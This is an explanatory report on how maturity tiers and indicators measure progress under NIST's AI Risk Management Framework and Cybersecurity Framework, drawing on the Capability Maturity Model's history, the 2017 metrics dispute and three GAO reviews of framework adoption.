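# Measuring maturity and progress in AI risk management frameworks

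## What maturity tiers and outcome indicators measure

A voluntary risk management framework is a published set of recommended practices that no law requires organisations to follow. Organisations use these frameworks to identify their risks, decide who is responsible for each one, and plan what to do when something goes wrong. A prominent example for artificial intelligence is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 under a 2020 act of Congress.

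Most AI risk management frameworks describe good practice but do not give an organisation a way to tell whether it is getting better at managing risk. People have tried to fill that gap with maturity models and indicators. A maturity model sorts organisations into stages, or tiers, according to how systematic their practices are. An indicator is a number tracked over time. Some indicators also describe an organisation's practices, such as the share of its AI systems with a written risk assessment, while others measure effects on people, such as the number of customers a system has harmed.

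### The structure of the AI RMF

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Under this definition, an organisation manages risk better when harmful events become rarer or milder. The framework is meant for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, training and culture across the organisation. Map establishes the context of a particular system: its purpose, its users, the people it could affect and the ways it could fail. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including response and recovery after an incident. The functions are divided into 19 categories and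 72 subcategories, most of them a single sentence long.

Measure 2.11, a typical subcategory, calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias, as identified under Map, and to document the results. A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. Under Map, staff note that the model might reject creditworthy applicants from some groups more often than from others. Under Measure 2.11, they compare the rejection rates and record the results. The bank has then met the subcategory, even if they find a large gap. Narrowing the gap belongs to Manage, where the bank also decides whether the system should go ahead.

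A few subcategories come closer to measuring results. Under Measure 2.6, for example, the organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. But NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so two banks could both meet Measure 2.6 while exposing their customers to quite different levels of risk.

NIST states that the actions in the core are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, and it lets users choose which subcategories to use. So a count of completed subcategories is not a score that NIST has endorsed. NIST also left out of the AI RMF the four Implementation Tiers from its earlier Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems to future work and says users can meanwhile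 expect mostly better processes, clearer documentation and greater awareness. A companion roadmap from NIST lists measuring the framework's effectiveness, with help from experts in program evaluation, among the top priorities.

Version 1.0 is now under revision. According to an update notice later added to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would presumably affect Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity. The four functions may well survive. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association and other trade groups urged the Commerce Department in February 2026 to keep the core structure, partly because companies had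 invested heavily in it.

### Where maturity models come from

Grading organisations by stages grew out of quality control in manufacturing. In *Quality Is Free* (1979), the management writer Philip Crosby set out a grid of five stages through which a company adopts quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software, and in 1986 Humphrey took their version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government wanted a way to judge its software contractors, so the institute published a questionnaire in 1987 and the first version of the full Capability Maturity Model in 1991.

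*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes five levels. At level 1, Initial, staff improvise, and success depends on individual effort. At level 2, Repeatable, managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects. At level 3, Defined, the organisation has a written standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it. At level 4, Managed, the organisation collects detailed measurements of its process and products and uses them to control both. At level 5, Optimizing, it uses those measurements to keep changing the process and to try out new methods. *AI Governance Maturity Models 101*, an undated primer for practitioners, illustrates AI governance with a data-ethics scale that has the same five level names.

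These levels form an ordinal scale, so the numbers show only rank. A level 4 organisation ranks above a level 2 organisation but is not twice as mature, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. An average of several levels, such as 2.7, looks more exact than the scale allows.

Anyone who places an organisation on a maturity ladder assumes that practices develop in a certain order and that later stages are better. Paulk and colleagues argued that skipping levels is "counterproductive" because later practices depend on earlier ones. If a company collects measurements before it has a standard process, each project does the work differently and nobody can compare the numbers. If managers cannot keep a schedule under control, staff drop peer reviews as soon as a deadline approaches. A level 1 organisation can still benefit from a higher-level practice, however.

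Paulk and colleagues also predicted that as an organisation matures, its projects' results should be closer to their targets and vary less around them, and the targets themselves should improve, with lower costs and shorter development times. For example, if ten projects of the same size are all due on May 1, the average delivery date should be closer to May 1 in a more mature organisation, with fewer projects far from it. Paulk and colleagues distinguished capability, the results a process leads one to expect, from performance, the results a project achieves. This distinction makes the prediction testable, because maturity levels can be recorded and compared with actual delivery dates.

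In 1993 there was hardly any such evidence for levels 4 and 5. Paulk and colleagues conceded that too few organisations had reached those levels to support general conclusions, and that they had defined them partly by analogy with other industries. They added that new technologies make results more variable, a caveat that applies with some force to AI. The results they meant were the cost, schedule, functionality and quality of software, not harm to outsiders. James Bach, one of the model's open opponents, attacked it sharply enough that Curtis, a co-author, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM*. Curtis attributed much of the criticism to misconceptions but granted that he had never thought the model perfect.

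For AI, the assumption about order is the easier one to challenge. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing AI ethics ladders build in the habits of large corporations. Some place senior management's support at the last stage, and others put written policy before practice. In a small company, the founder often starts the work, and written policy may come late. One start-up worried that it would score poorly on a maturity model because it had never turned its existing processes into company-wide policy.

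### Process, output and outcome indicators

A process indicator measures what an organisation does, an output indicator measures what that activity directly produces, and an outcome indicator measures what happens as a result, such as incidents, losses or the time taken to contain a failure. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs and so might give warning of it, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards.

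A hypothetical lender with 20 AI systems illustrates how maturity tiers and outcome indicators can diverge. In the first year, it has documented risk assessments for 5 systems. Its managers order more assessments, and by the end of the second year 18 systems have one.

| Indicator | Kind | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a documented risk assessment | Process, leading | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
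| Faults that staff fixed because of an assessment | Output, leading | 4 | 5 |
| Incidents that harmed customers | Outcome, lagging | 12 | 12 |

The process score rose by 65 percentage points, but harm did not change because the staff assessed the easy systems first. These were 13 internal tools for jobs such as transcribing meetings and searching documents. They had caused only one of the 12 incidents in the first year, so even flawless assessments of them could have prevented no more than one incident in twelve. The two systems still without an assessment, the loan-screening model and the customer chatbot, caused 9 incidents in the first year and 10 in the second. The five systems assessed at the outset together caused 2 incidents each year.

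Coverage of this kind is meant to be a leading indicator, but it would be one only if incidents regularly fell after coverage rose, which did not happen at the hypothetical lender.

Outcome indicators can also mislead. If the number of loan applications had doubled between the two years, 12 incidents would mean half as much harm per application, so the count alone can hide an improvement. If the lender had opened a complaints line, recorded incidents might have risen from 12 to 20 with no additional harm, because staff heard about more of it. The count also varies by chance. If incidents occur independently at a steady underlying rate of 12 a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 3.5 (the square root of 12), so a year with only 8 or 9 would be unremarkable and would probably reflect luck rather than better management.

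Computer security has used a similar division for years. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* lists three kinds of metrics. Implementation metrics record whether security controls are in place, effectiveness and efficiency metrics record what the controls achieve, and impact metrics record how security events affect the business or its mission. NIST's current guide to choosing such measures, Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), replaced a 2008 edition. For AI, NIST's Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF, suggests practical steps that include collecting bug rates and severity, time to response and time to repair. These figures are closer to outcomes than a count of documents is, but the Playbook is voluntary, like the framework, so organizations need not collect them.

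### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The lender's 90% is a valid measure of the share of systems that have an assessment, but not of how safe its customers are.

Reliability is whether different assessors reach the same score. If one assessor counts 18 documented assessments and another, looking at the same files, rejects seven of them because they contain no test results and so counts 11, the score is unreliable. (NIST also uses "valid and reliable" as a quality of AI systems, as in Measure 2.5, where the words describe how a system performs and not how well someone has scored an organisation.)

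According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If the lender ties bonuses to coverage, its managers can reach 100% in an afternoon by filling in a one-page template for every system. NIST also warns in the AI RMF that metrics can reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact, and that people can oversimplify them, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. In a milder case from the early history of the Capability Maturity Model, Paulk and colleagues complained that people too often mistook the 1987 questionnaire, a simple tool for finding weak spots, for the model itself.

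Validity and reliability can conflict. When Dotan and colleagues turned the AI RMF into a questionnaire, they rendered Measure 2.11 as a statement that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias and fairness issues. They deliberately avoided statements such as "Our AI systems are fair". The choice is easy to defend because an assessor can ask to see the evaluation and its date, whereas two assessors might disagree about what "fair" means. A company also controls its procedures more directly than it controls harm, which may be rare or slow to appear. But the bank with the large gap in its rejection rates can truthfully agree with the statement. *AI Governance Maturity Models 101* acknowledges the same weakness in current models and recommends adding incident rates and statistical measures of bias. This seems sensible, though incident rates also depend on exposure, detection and chance.

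### What to ask of a score

Three questions apply to any tier or indicator: what is measured, who measures it, and what the score predicts. The invented lender's 90% measures paperwork, which is enough to rule out reading it as a safety record.

An organisation can assess itself or have an outside body do it. In a self-assessment, the lender's compliance staff count their own documents, which is cheap and draws on inside knowledge, but they have an obvious interest in the result. In a third-party assessment, an outsider examines the evidence and can reject the one-page templates. But using an outsider does not fix a poor choice of measure. An auditor who confirms that 18 systems have proper assessments has confirmed a process score, which does not measure outcomes such as the 12 incidents.

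Prediction is the hardest of the three to establish. It would require scoring many organisations and then recording what went wrong at each, allowing for how many people their systems reach. Few companies keep such records. Dotan and colleagues cite a survey of large companies' reporting for 2022, in which 76% reported ethics commitments, dedicated staff or public thought leadership on AI, 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log.

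## The tiers of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The four Implementation Tiers that NIST left out of the AI RMF come from its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks and other computer security failures. NIST developed the CSF under an executive order of February 2013 and published version 1.0 a year later, mainly for organisations that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Version 1.1 followed in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. The tiers are Partial (Tier 1), Risk Informed (Tier 2), Repeatable (Tier 3) and Adaptive (Tier 4). They closely resemble the levels of the Capability Maturity Model, and many organisations use them as maturity levels, although NIST wrote for years that they were not.

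NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, version 1.1 (2018), has three parts: the Core, Profiles and tiers. The Core is a list of desired results, such as protecting stored data, in 23 categories under five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A Profile is an organisation's own selection from that list. The organisation writes a Current Profile of the results it already achieves and a Target Profile of the results it wants, then plans its work around the gaps between them. A tier describes how rigorously the organisation manages cyber risk as a whole, and the tier that managers choose to aim for influences which gaps they close first.

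### What each tier describes

NIST describes each tier in version 1.1 under three headings: how staff set priorities and practices, how widely the organisation uses a common approach, and how it deals with suppliers, customers and others who face the same threats.

| Tier | Risk management process | Integration across the organisation | Dealings with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Partial | Informal and sometimes reactive; priorities may ignore threats and business needs | Limited awareness of cyber risk; staff act case by case | No exchange of information; little awareness of risks from suppliers |
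| 2, Risk Informed | Managers approve practices, which may not be policy for the whole organisation; risks or business needs set priorities | Awareness without a common approach; staff share information informally and seldom repeat risk assessments | Some information comes in, but the organisation may not share its own; action on supplier risks is inconsistent |
| 3, Repeatable | Formal policy, with regular updates as threats and the business change | One approach throughout; trained staff follow it, and senior executives discuss cyber risk regularly | Regular exchange in both directions; usually formal action on supplier risks, such as written agreements |
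| 4, Adaptive | Staff change practices in the light of past incidents and predictive indicators | Executives monitor cyber risk alongside financial risk and budget for current and predicted threats | Continuous analysis and sharing; real-time or near real-time information on supplier risks |

A hypothetical water company could pass through all four tiers. It supplies a mid-sized city and controls its pumps with an outside vendor's remote-access software.

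At a Tier 1 water utility, a technician updates the pump controllers only when something breaks. If ransomware locks the billing office's files, the office restores them from a backup without telling the control room. Nobody has listed the outsiders who can log in to the pumps or the hospitals that depend on them.

At Tier 2, the chief engineer has approved a rule that the pump controllers get security updates first, because supplying water matters more than sending bills. But the rule applies only in the control room. A consultant once assessed the company's risks, and nobody has planned a second assessment. The company receives warnings from an information-sharing centre for water utilities but sends none back. Its managers know that the remote-access software is a weak point, yet the vendor's contract contains no security terms.

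By Tier 3, the board has turned the engineer's rule into policy for the whole company and reviews it as threats change. The head of security meets the finance director every month. The vendor's contract, which a member of staff checks, now requires it to report any breach within a day. The company also tells other utilities about attacks on its systems.

At Tier 4, when attackers break into a utility in the next state, the water company's staff try the same attack on their own systems and change their defences within days. The directors consider cyber risk in the same meeting as drought and debt, and they budget for the attacks they expect next year. Staff are notified immediately of new flaws in the vendor's software and warn other utilities.

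### Whether every organisation should aim for Tier 4

NIST has never asked every organisation to reach the highest tier. Version 1.0 of its *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) included the sentence "Tiers do not represent maturity levels", which NIST kept in version 1.1 (2018). In both versions, NIST encouraged organisations at Tier 1 to consider moving to Tier 2 or higher. Otherwise, it encouraged a move in version 1.0 if it "would reduce cybersecurity risk and be cost effective", and in version 1.1 if a cost-benefit analysis showed a "feasible and cost-effective reduction" in risk. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) kept the cost-benefit test, added that a higher tier also makes sense where "risks or mandates" are greater, and dropped the sentence about maturity levels.

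Suppose the water company is at Tier 2 and expects cyber incidents to cost it $400,000 in an average year. Reaching Tier 3 would cost $150,000 a year and cut the expected loss to $150,000, leaving the company $100,000 better off. Tier 4 would cost another $300,000 a year and cut the expected loss only to $90,000, a saving of $60,000. On NIST's test, the company should stop at Tier 3. A company with ten times the losses and the same costs should move to Tier 4, because that last step would save it $600,000. The right tier therefore depends on context, and two organisations can be at different tiers while both manage their risks sensibly.

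But few companies have figures like these. NIST wrote in version 1.1 that organisations would "ideally" be able to put values on their risks and on the costs and benefits of reducing them, but it left much of the measurement this requires outside the framework's scope. The water company would also count only its own losses. If an attack cut off the supply, households and hospitals would suffer much of the harm, and the company could leave all of that out of its calculation. NIST asks organisations to choose a tier that reduces risk to levels "acceptable to the organization", which may not be acceptable to customers.

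### Why organisations treat the tiers as maturity levels

NIST made it hard not to read the tiers as maturity levels. It numbered them, gave the third the same name as level 2 of the Capability Maturity Model, and wrote that they describe an "increasing degree of rigor and sophistication". It also suggested that organisations consult existing maturity models when choosing a tier. *The Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2019), a set of NIST slides from the year after that version came out, described the tiers as a "qualitative measure" of risk management practices.

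Many people also want a single number. A board member who asks how the company is doing would rather hear "Tier 3" than read a list of gaps in a Profile. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop 2017 Summary* (2017), participants at a workshop that May agreed that the tiers were not a strict "maturity model", but also that an organisation was becoming more mature if it took on the characteristics of higher tiers. They discussed whether there should be a Tier 0 and why there were four tiers rather than five. Some had found it difficult to use the tiers to score individual results in the Core.

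People still use the tiers to rate maturity. ISMS Copilot, a vendor of compliance software, offers a template for version 2.0 of the framework in which users rate every relevant category and subcategory from 0 to 4. A rating of 0 means "Not Implemented", and ratings 1 to 4 are named after the tiers. The ratings feed into a summary of "overall maturity by function".

Such scores are hard to interpret because a tier describes a way of managing risk, while a subcategory describes a result. If the water company rates itself 3 for protecting stored data, the score might mean that it has an encryption policy, that staff follow the policy, or that the data on most of its machines is encrypted, and only the last would do much to stop a thief.

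A maturity score also doesn't show whether a result is worth its cost. NIST says an organisation may find it is spending too much on some results and can move the money elsewhere. On a maturity scale, that overspending looks like a high score. The water company could spend $300,000 a year on reaching Tier 4 while the vendor's engineers still shared one password for the pumps. NIST tried to prevent this by basing successful use of the framework on the results in the Target Profile and "not upon Tier determination".

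Still, there is some basis for reading the tiers as maturity levels. An organisation that has moved from Tier 1 to Tier 3 has more systematic practices, which is most of what maturity models are supposed to measure. But NIST published no data with the tiers on whether such an organisation also suffers fewer or milder attacks.

### The 2017 dispute over metrics

NIST came closest to making the tiers an official measure in January 2017, when the first draft of version 1.1 of its *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2017) added a section entitled "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity". The section distinguished measures, which are objective and quantifiable data, from metrics, which combine measures to help people make decisions. It proposed the tiers as a metric of general practices, "an overarching 1 – 4 qualitative metric", and the results in the Core as a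 metric of management. The level below these metrics consisted of measures of specific activities, such as how often an organisation updates its Profile, and of technical controls.

The draft also paired leading and lagging metrics for people in different jobs. For someone responsible for stored data, the leading metric was whether protections were in place, and the lagging metric was whether anyone had altered, deleted or stolen data without permission. For a senior executive, the leading metric was communicating a strategy for data security, and the lagging metric was the percentage of time systems stayed up. These lagging metrics are close to outcome indicators. If NIST had kept them, organisations would have had a rough model for checking whether their practices were working.

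NIST went too far when it claimed that the management metrics together equal "a reduction (or not) of cybersecurity risk". It gave no method for adding them up, and elsewhere in the section it admitted that the effect of security on a business is hard to isolate. In its example, a bank strengthens its login checks to attract online customers. If customer numbers rise, the cause might be the new checks, the advertising or both. AFCEA, a professional association for defence and government technology, quoted NIST's Barrett as saying that the agency had introduced measurement "to get the conversation started".

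NIST received 129 responses to the draft and published anonymous examples in its *Initial Analysis of Responses to Request for Comment (RFC) on Cybersecurity Framework* (2017). Several respondents worried about regulators. NIST had written that organisations could measure themselves internally, through an external audit, or through conformity assessment (a check against a standard). One respondent predicted that regulators would take this as approval of audits and issue "guidance" that company lawyers would treat as binding. Another claimed that most companies feared the cybersecurity auditor more than the attacker. CyberScoop's *Business lobby pushes back on NIST Framework measurement plans* described the proposal as a plan to add third-party measurement. This slightly overstates the proposal, since the draft offered outside audits as an option and the framework remained voluntary.

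Confidentiality was another worry. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Update to the Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2017), the business federation supported most of the draft and agreed that metrics can help companies improve. But it argued that nobody should compel a company, formally or informally, to disclose its metrics, and that regulators, investors and security researchers should see them only if the company agreed. The Chamber also reported that it had recently opposed an unnamed bill that at first would have required work on outcome-based metrics of the framework's effectiveness. It was more supportive of measuring the government's performance, and proposed comparing the number of attacks that businesses report with the number that the authorities investigate, attribute and prosecute.

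While some critics wanted less measurement, others called the new section important but confusing and asked for examples. One respondent complained that companies still had no independent way to measure how much a control had reduced their risk, or whether it was worth the cost. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a quantitative model of cyber risk, and the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, jointly asked NIST to begin a new process on putting the framework into practice, which could include that model.

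About 1,200 people took part in the May workshop, in person or online. Many worried about what outsiders would do with an organisation's measurements, and some suggested removing measurement from the framework document so that it would get proper attention. In its summary, NIST concluded that measurement was "bigger than the Framework itself" and added it to the framework's Roadmap, a companion list of topics for further work.

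The section NIST published in April 2018, "Self-Assessing Cybersecurity Risk with the Framework", is much narrower. NIST removed the table of metrics and measures, the paired metrics for each job and the reference to conformity assessment. It still allowed third-party assessment as an option, and still listed finding one's current tier as a way to evaluate one's own approach. It warned organisations against relying on "artificial indicators" of their progress. The Internet Security Alliance (2018) applauded the new emphasis on internal assessment when it appeared in the second draft. Whether the framework was making organisations safer remained an open question, which the Government Accountability Office later took up.

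The objections partly conflicted. One respondent argued that companies should use metrics only to compare themselves with their own past until someone had developed and validated a way to calibrate the metrics across firms. That condition is reasonable, but researchers could hardly meet it without data from many firms, which other respondents refused to share. At the workshop, the Department of Homeland Security described a planned repository of cyber incident data, meant partly for insurers. Participants in that session were reluctant to share data because regulators might use it to sue or penalise them. Pooling anonymous data would remove some of that risk, and NIST had asked how companies already did this.

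### Comparing firms by tier

Buyers have a reason to compare tiers. The water company cannot inspect its vendor's offices every week, but the vendor's tier would give it some indication of how the vendor manages risk. In version 1.1, NIST encouraged organisations to use tiers when managing risk with their partners. The consensus in the workshop's session on supply chains was that most organisations would not accept goods or services from a supplier at Tier 1 or 2. That would make Tier 3 a minimum standard in practice, although NIST never set one.

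But the tiers are too loosely defined for this purpose. One respondent told NIST that the descriptions of the risk management process at Tiers 2 and 3 were "remarkably similar" and that companies struggled to tell them apart. At Tier 2, managers approve practices that may not be organisation-wide policy, and at Tier 3, the practices are formally approved as policy. If the water company's engineer emails the update rule to every department but the board never votes on it, one assessor could reasonably choose Tier 2 and another Tier 3.

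NIST also gives no rule for combining the three headings. A company at Tier 3 for its process and integration but Tier 1 for its dealings with outsiders could report itself as Tier 3, Tier 1, or an average of 2.3. It could also choose what to rate, because NIST lets an organisation set different target tiers for different lines of business. A vendor's "Tier 3" might therefore cover its best-run product and not the one that controls the pumps.

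One respondent warned that the tiers could have "unintended anticompetitive consequences" unless there is a common method for assigning them and a limit on how outsiders use them. A small supplier that honestly rates itself Tier 2 could lose a contract to a larger rival that generously rates itself Tier 3. Comparing an organisation with its own past is safer, provided that each assessment uses the same criteria and the same kind of evidence.

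A Target Profile would serve buyers better than a tier. Several participants at the workshop suggested that customers use these profiles to set minimum requirements for each supplier, based on how much access the supplier has to their systems. The water company could require every engineer at the vendor to have a separate login and ask for proof. This is more work than asking for a tier, but the vendor could not meet the requirement just by describing how it manages risk.

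### Version 2.0 and NIST's measurement guide

In version 2.0, NIST added a sixth function, Govern, and rewrote the tiers to match. An appendix now illustrates each tier under two headings, for cyber risk governance and cyber risk management. In a quick-start guide to the tiers, NIST recommends applying them to Profiles and says they can help an organisation find needed improvements and "monitor progress" in making them. NIST also dropped the old sentence about maturity levels, so its guidance is now closer to how many organisations were already using the tiers. The guidance still does not specify which evidence puts an organisation in Tier 3. At least one method for scoring AI risk management nonetheless reuses the tiers.

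NIST gives its advice on numerical measures in a separate guide, SP 800-55. In 2017 a respondent asked NIST to build the 2008 edition into the framework, but NIST revised it separately instead. Schroeder and colleagues' new edition appeared in December 2024 in two volumes, one on choosing measures and the other on running a measurement programme. They distinguish measurement, which produces numbers, from qualitative assessment, which sorts things into categories or levels, so the framework's tiers are qualitative even though they are numbered.

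Under the guide, the water company could measure implementation by the share of pump controllers with current software, effectiveness by the share of simulated break-ins that staff detect, efficiency by the hours staff take to install an urgent fix, and impact by the hours of water supply lost to attacks. It could track all four without choosing a tier. Customers would care most about lost supply, but that figure could stay at zero for years even at Tier 1 if nobody attacked, so the company would need to track the other three as well.

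## Three US government reviews of what the Cybersecurity Framework achieved

The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 gave NIST a legal mandate for the Cybersecurity Framework and required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to review it in a series of reports. The first, in 2015, mostly covered how agencies promoted the framework. Three later reports, in 2018, 2020 and 2022, covered who was using it and whether it helped. In 2022, eight years after NIST published the framework, GAO still could not answer either question for most of the country's critical infrastructure.

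US policy divides that infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, dams and financial services, and assigns each to one or two of nine federal agencies. For example, the Treasury leads on financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on water. Each sector also has a coordinating council, usually made up of companies and trade associations.

### 2018: no count of users

For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), GAO's auditors first examined how much anyone knew about adoption of the framework. Over 11 months, they read guidance and plans and asked officials of the agencies and councils whether they had any qualitative or quantitative way to measure use. None of the nine agencies had measured it, and none of the councils reported a measure, although three of them (for defence contractors, health care and transport) did not answer the question.

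The agencies had plenty of figures on their own activity. Twelve of the 16 sectors had guidance on applying the framework. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had held 165 industry briefings and counted more than 7,700 downloads of a toolkit for smaller businesses. The download count indicates interest in the toolkit but doesn't measure how many people used it.

It also wasn't clear what the agencies should count. In a December 2013 memo, NIST defined adoption as any use of the framework as a key part of an organisation's systematic process for dealing with cyber risk, but it left this definition out of the framework two months later. People who helped develop the framework had worried about making it look like regulation, and NIST thought a definition might discourage organisations from adapting the framework to their needs. Some organisations told NIST they had adopted the framework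 in as little as six hours. A simple count of adopters would treat them the same as companies that had spent years rebuilding their security around it.

Other groups had surveyed use of the framework. In one survey, 62% of 126 health-care security professionals said their organisations used it. In another, about two-thirds of 53 oil and gas companies used it in some way. A third survey, of 338 IT and security professionals, found adoption of up to 19% within a single sector. GAO warned that these figures could not be generalised to a whole sector because the samples were small or non-random. Researchers from Harvard and three other universities did draw a random sample of 100 publicly traded companies to test a questionnaire, but only one company replied.

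### 2020: twelve satisfied users

Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported that two of the nine agencies had methods for determining adoption, two had begun to develop them and five had none. The Department of Defense monitored whether contracts followed its security rules, which overlap with the framework. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, could use the risk reports that an executive order required federal agencies to submit.

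GAO also asked whether the framework had led to better protection. Its auditors interviewed officials at 12 organisations, two from each of six high-risk sectors. Six organisations used the whole framework and six used parts of it. Two of the partial users counted themselves as users because they followed ISO 27001, an international security standard that overlaps with the framework. Four organisations reported great improvement, six reported some, and two reported little. GAO reported that all 12 had seen benefits, although one of the two reporting little improvement could not name any specific improvement in its protection.

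This is weak evidence that the framework works, partly because GAO chose the 12 organisations from lists of known users. It asked councils, trade associations and information-sharing centres for the lists, then randomly picked one large and one smaller organisation per sector. Random selection kept the auditors from choosing favourites, but the sample could not include organisations that had tried the framework and given up, or had never heard of it. The sample was also very small. If 22% of all users were dissatisfied, a random sample of 12 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

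The ratings came from interviews, not from incident records or tests of defences. Officials who have spent money on a framework have a reason to think well of it, and even honest ones may not know how many attacks it prevented.

GAO also had no comparison group to show whether organisations would have improved without the framework. Its example of "some improvement" was an organisation that benefited but could have achieved the same results without the framework. One organisation that reported some improvement said it would have used another framework instead. The four reports of great improvement are therefore the clearest claims that the framework itself made a difference. But GAO's definition of "great" included extra funding for cybersecurity as well as lower risk, and one of the four organisations said the framework's common language had helped it win budget increases. A bigger budget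 may well lead to better security, but it is an input rather than a security outcome.

GAO concluded that the extent to which the 16 sectors were better protecting themselves would stay "largely unknown" until the agencies collected and reported results, and it recommended that all nine agencies do so.

### 2022: improvements in two sectors

For the third review, GAO checked what the agencies had done about its earlier recommendations. Its auditors read the agencies' surveys, polls and technical assessments and interviewed their officials. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that by November 2021 the agencies had determined the extent of framework adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing in nine. They had identified improvements in two sectors, taken first steps to do so in three and had no effort under way in the other 11. GAO counted agencies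 in 2020 and sectors in 2022, so the figures are not directly comparable, but water was the only sector with a new result on adoption.

The evidence of adoption differed across the three sectors. For defence contractors, it was that about 95% of contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring certain security measures. Contractors had agreed to these measures, but the Defense Department's inspector general had found in 2019 that the department did not always track whether they carried them out. For government facilities, the evidence was an assessment of 96 federal agencies, which rated 71 at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. For water, EPA counted 146 adopters among the 264 utilities eligible for its voluntary assessments.

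The water figures are the closest thing in the three reviews to a before-and-after measurement. At their first assessment, the 146 utilities reported carrying out 38% of the activities that EPA had derived from the framework. After two follow-up assessments, they reported 50%. GAO described this rise of 12 percentage points as an increase of about 32%, which is correct relative to the starting point.

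It is hard to say how much of the rise EPA or the framework caused. The utilities had asked for help, so they were probably keener than most, and the figures cover only those that completed all three assessments. EPA also had no comparison group. If similar utilities outside the programme had gone from 38% to 46% over the same period, because of news about ransomware or pressure from insurers, the programme could account for only about 4 points of the 12-point rise. EPA also measured activities, such as training staff and listing best practices, rather than break-ins or interruptions to the water supply.

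In the government facilities sector, the improvements were mostly things that federal bodies had published or set up, such as a guide to cyber threats and tools for collecting standardised security data. These may be useful, but they are little evidence of whether any building or network became safer.

The other agencies mostly struggled to get survey responses. The Department of Energy polled 145 experts at 77 companies, of whom 59% said they used both the framework and the department's own maturity model. When it asked about results, 57 people replied, and 12 of them reported better basic security practices. Of the 100 small and medium-sized businesses that replied to a DHS survey, 63 used the framework. None of the eight sectors that DHS led had more than 40 respondents, although each contains thousands of businesses. The Department of Transportation received 857 responses but had not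 finished analysing them.

### What stopped the agencies from measuring

An agency with a complete list of a framework's users would still not know whether the framework helped them, for example whether they suffered fewer attacks than non-users. In 2018, officials in the communications sector told GAO that measuring use too closely would waste resources because use is "not a proxy" for security. They were right that use is not a proxy, but the list would still be worth having because nobody can compare users with non-users without it.

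The obstacle agencies named most often, cited by eight of the nine in both 2020 and 2022, was that the framework is voluntary and nobody has to report on it. Agencies can therefore only ask for information, and they learn nothing about organisations that don't reply. Transportation officials told GAO that the organisations willing to share information would not represent their sector. The Treasury said it had no power to make financial firms answer and could hardly survey all 800,000 of them. It would not need to survey them all, because a random sample of 1,000 firms would give a percentage accurate to within about 3 points, however large the sector, if they all replied. But the university researchers found that firms see risks in replying and do not want to invite regulation. The Department of Agriculture sent a request to about 350 representatives of its sector and got too few answers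 to use.

Even organisations that were willing to report had no agreed metric to use. NIST had withdrawn most of its proposed metrics after the 2017 dispute. The agriculture sector ranges from family farms to large food wholesalers, and a measure that suits one may be meaningless for the other. Council officials for communications and health care said improvement was difficult to measure consistently and without subjective judgement. If each organisation picks its own measure, an agency cannot combine the results, even if hundreds of organisations report success.

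A related problem, which five agencies named in 2022, is attributing improvements to the framework when many companies follow several standards at once. Energy officials gave GAO the example of a company that installs a tool in line with the framework. If the tool stops an attack, the company would not know whether to credit the tool or the framework. In its response to the 2020 review, the department had said it was potentially misleading to suggest that anyone could accurately attribute improvements to a single initiative. GAO disagreed, saying that organisations could report improvements by drawing on several sources, including case studies on NIST's website. That does not really answer the objection, because a case study of one organisation has no comparison group. Comparing many similar organisations, some using the framework and some not, might answer it.

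In 2018 GAO presented scarce skills and competing priorities as obstacles to using the framework, which is mainly what they are. By 2022 it also listed them as obstacles to measuring adoption. They can block measurement because the person who would put the framework into practice is usually the one who would have to fill in the questionnaire. At a small utility, that person may also run the billing system and may not recognise the framework's name. If such utilities don't reply, the survey misses the weakest organisations and its average comes out too high. Some companies also put physical security, product contamination or storms ahead of cyber risk, and a survey about cyber risk is presumably an even lower priority. The agencies had competing priorities too, and health officials said that Covid-19 and a rise in ransomware attacks had drawn attention away from determining adoption.

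### Recommendations closed since 2022

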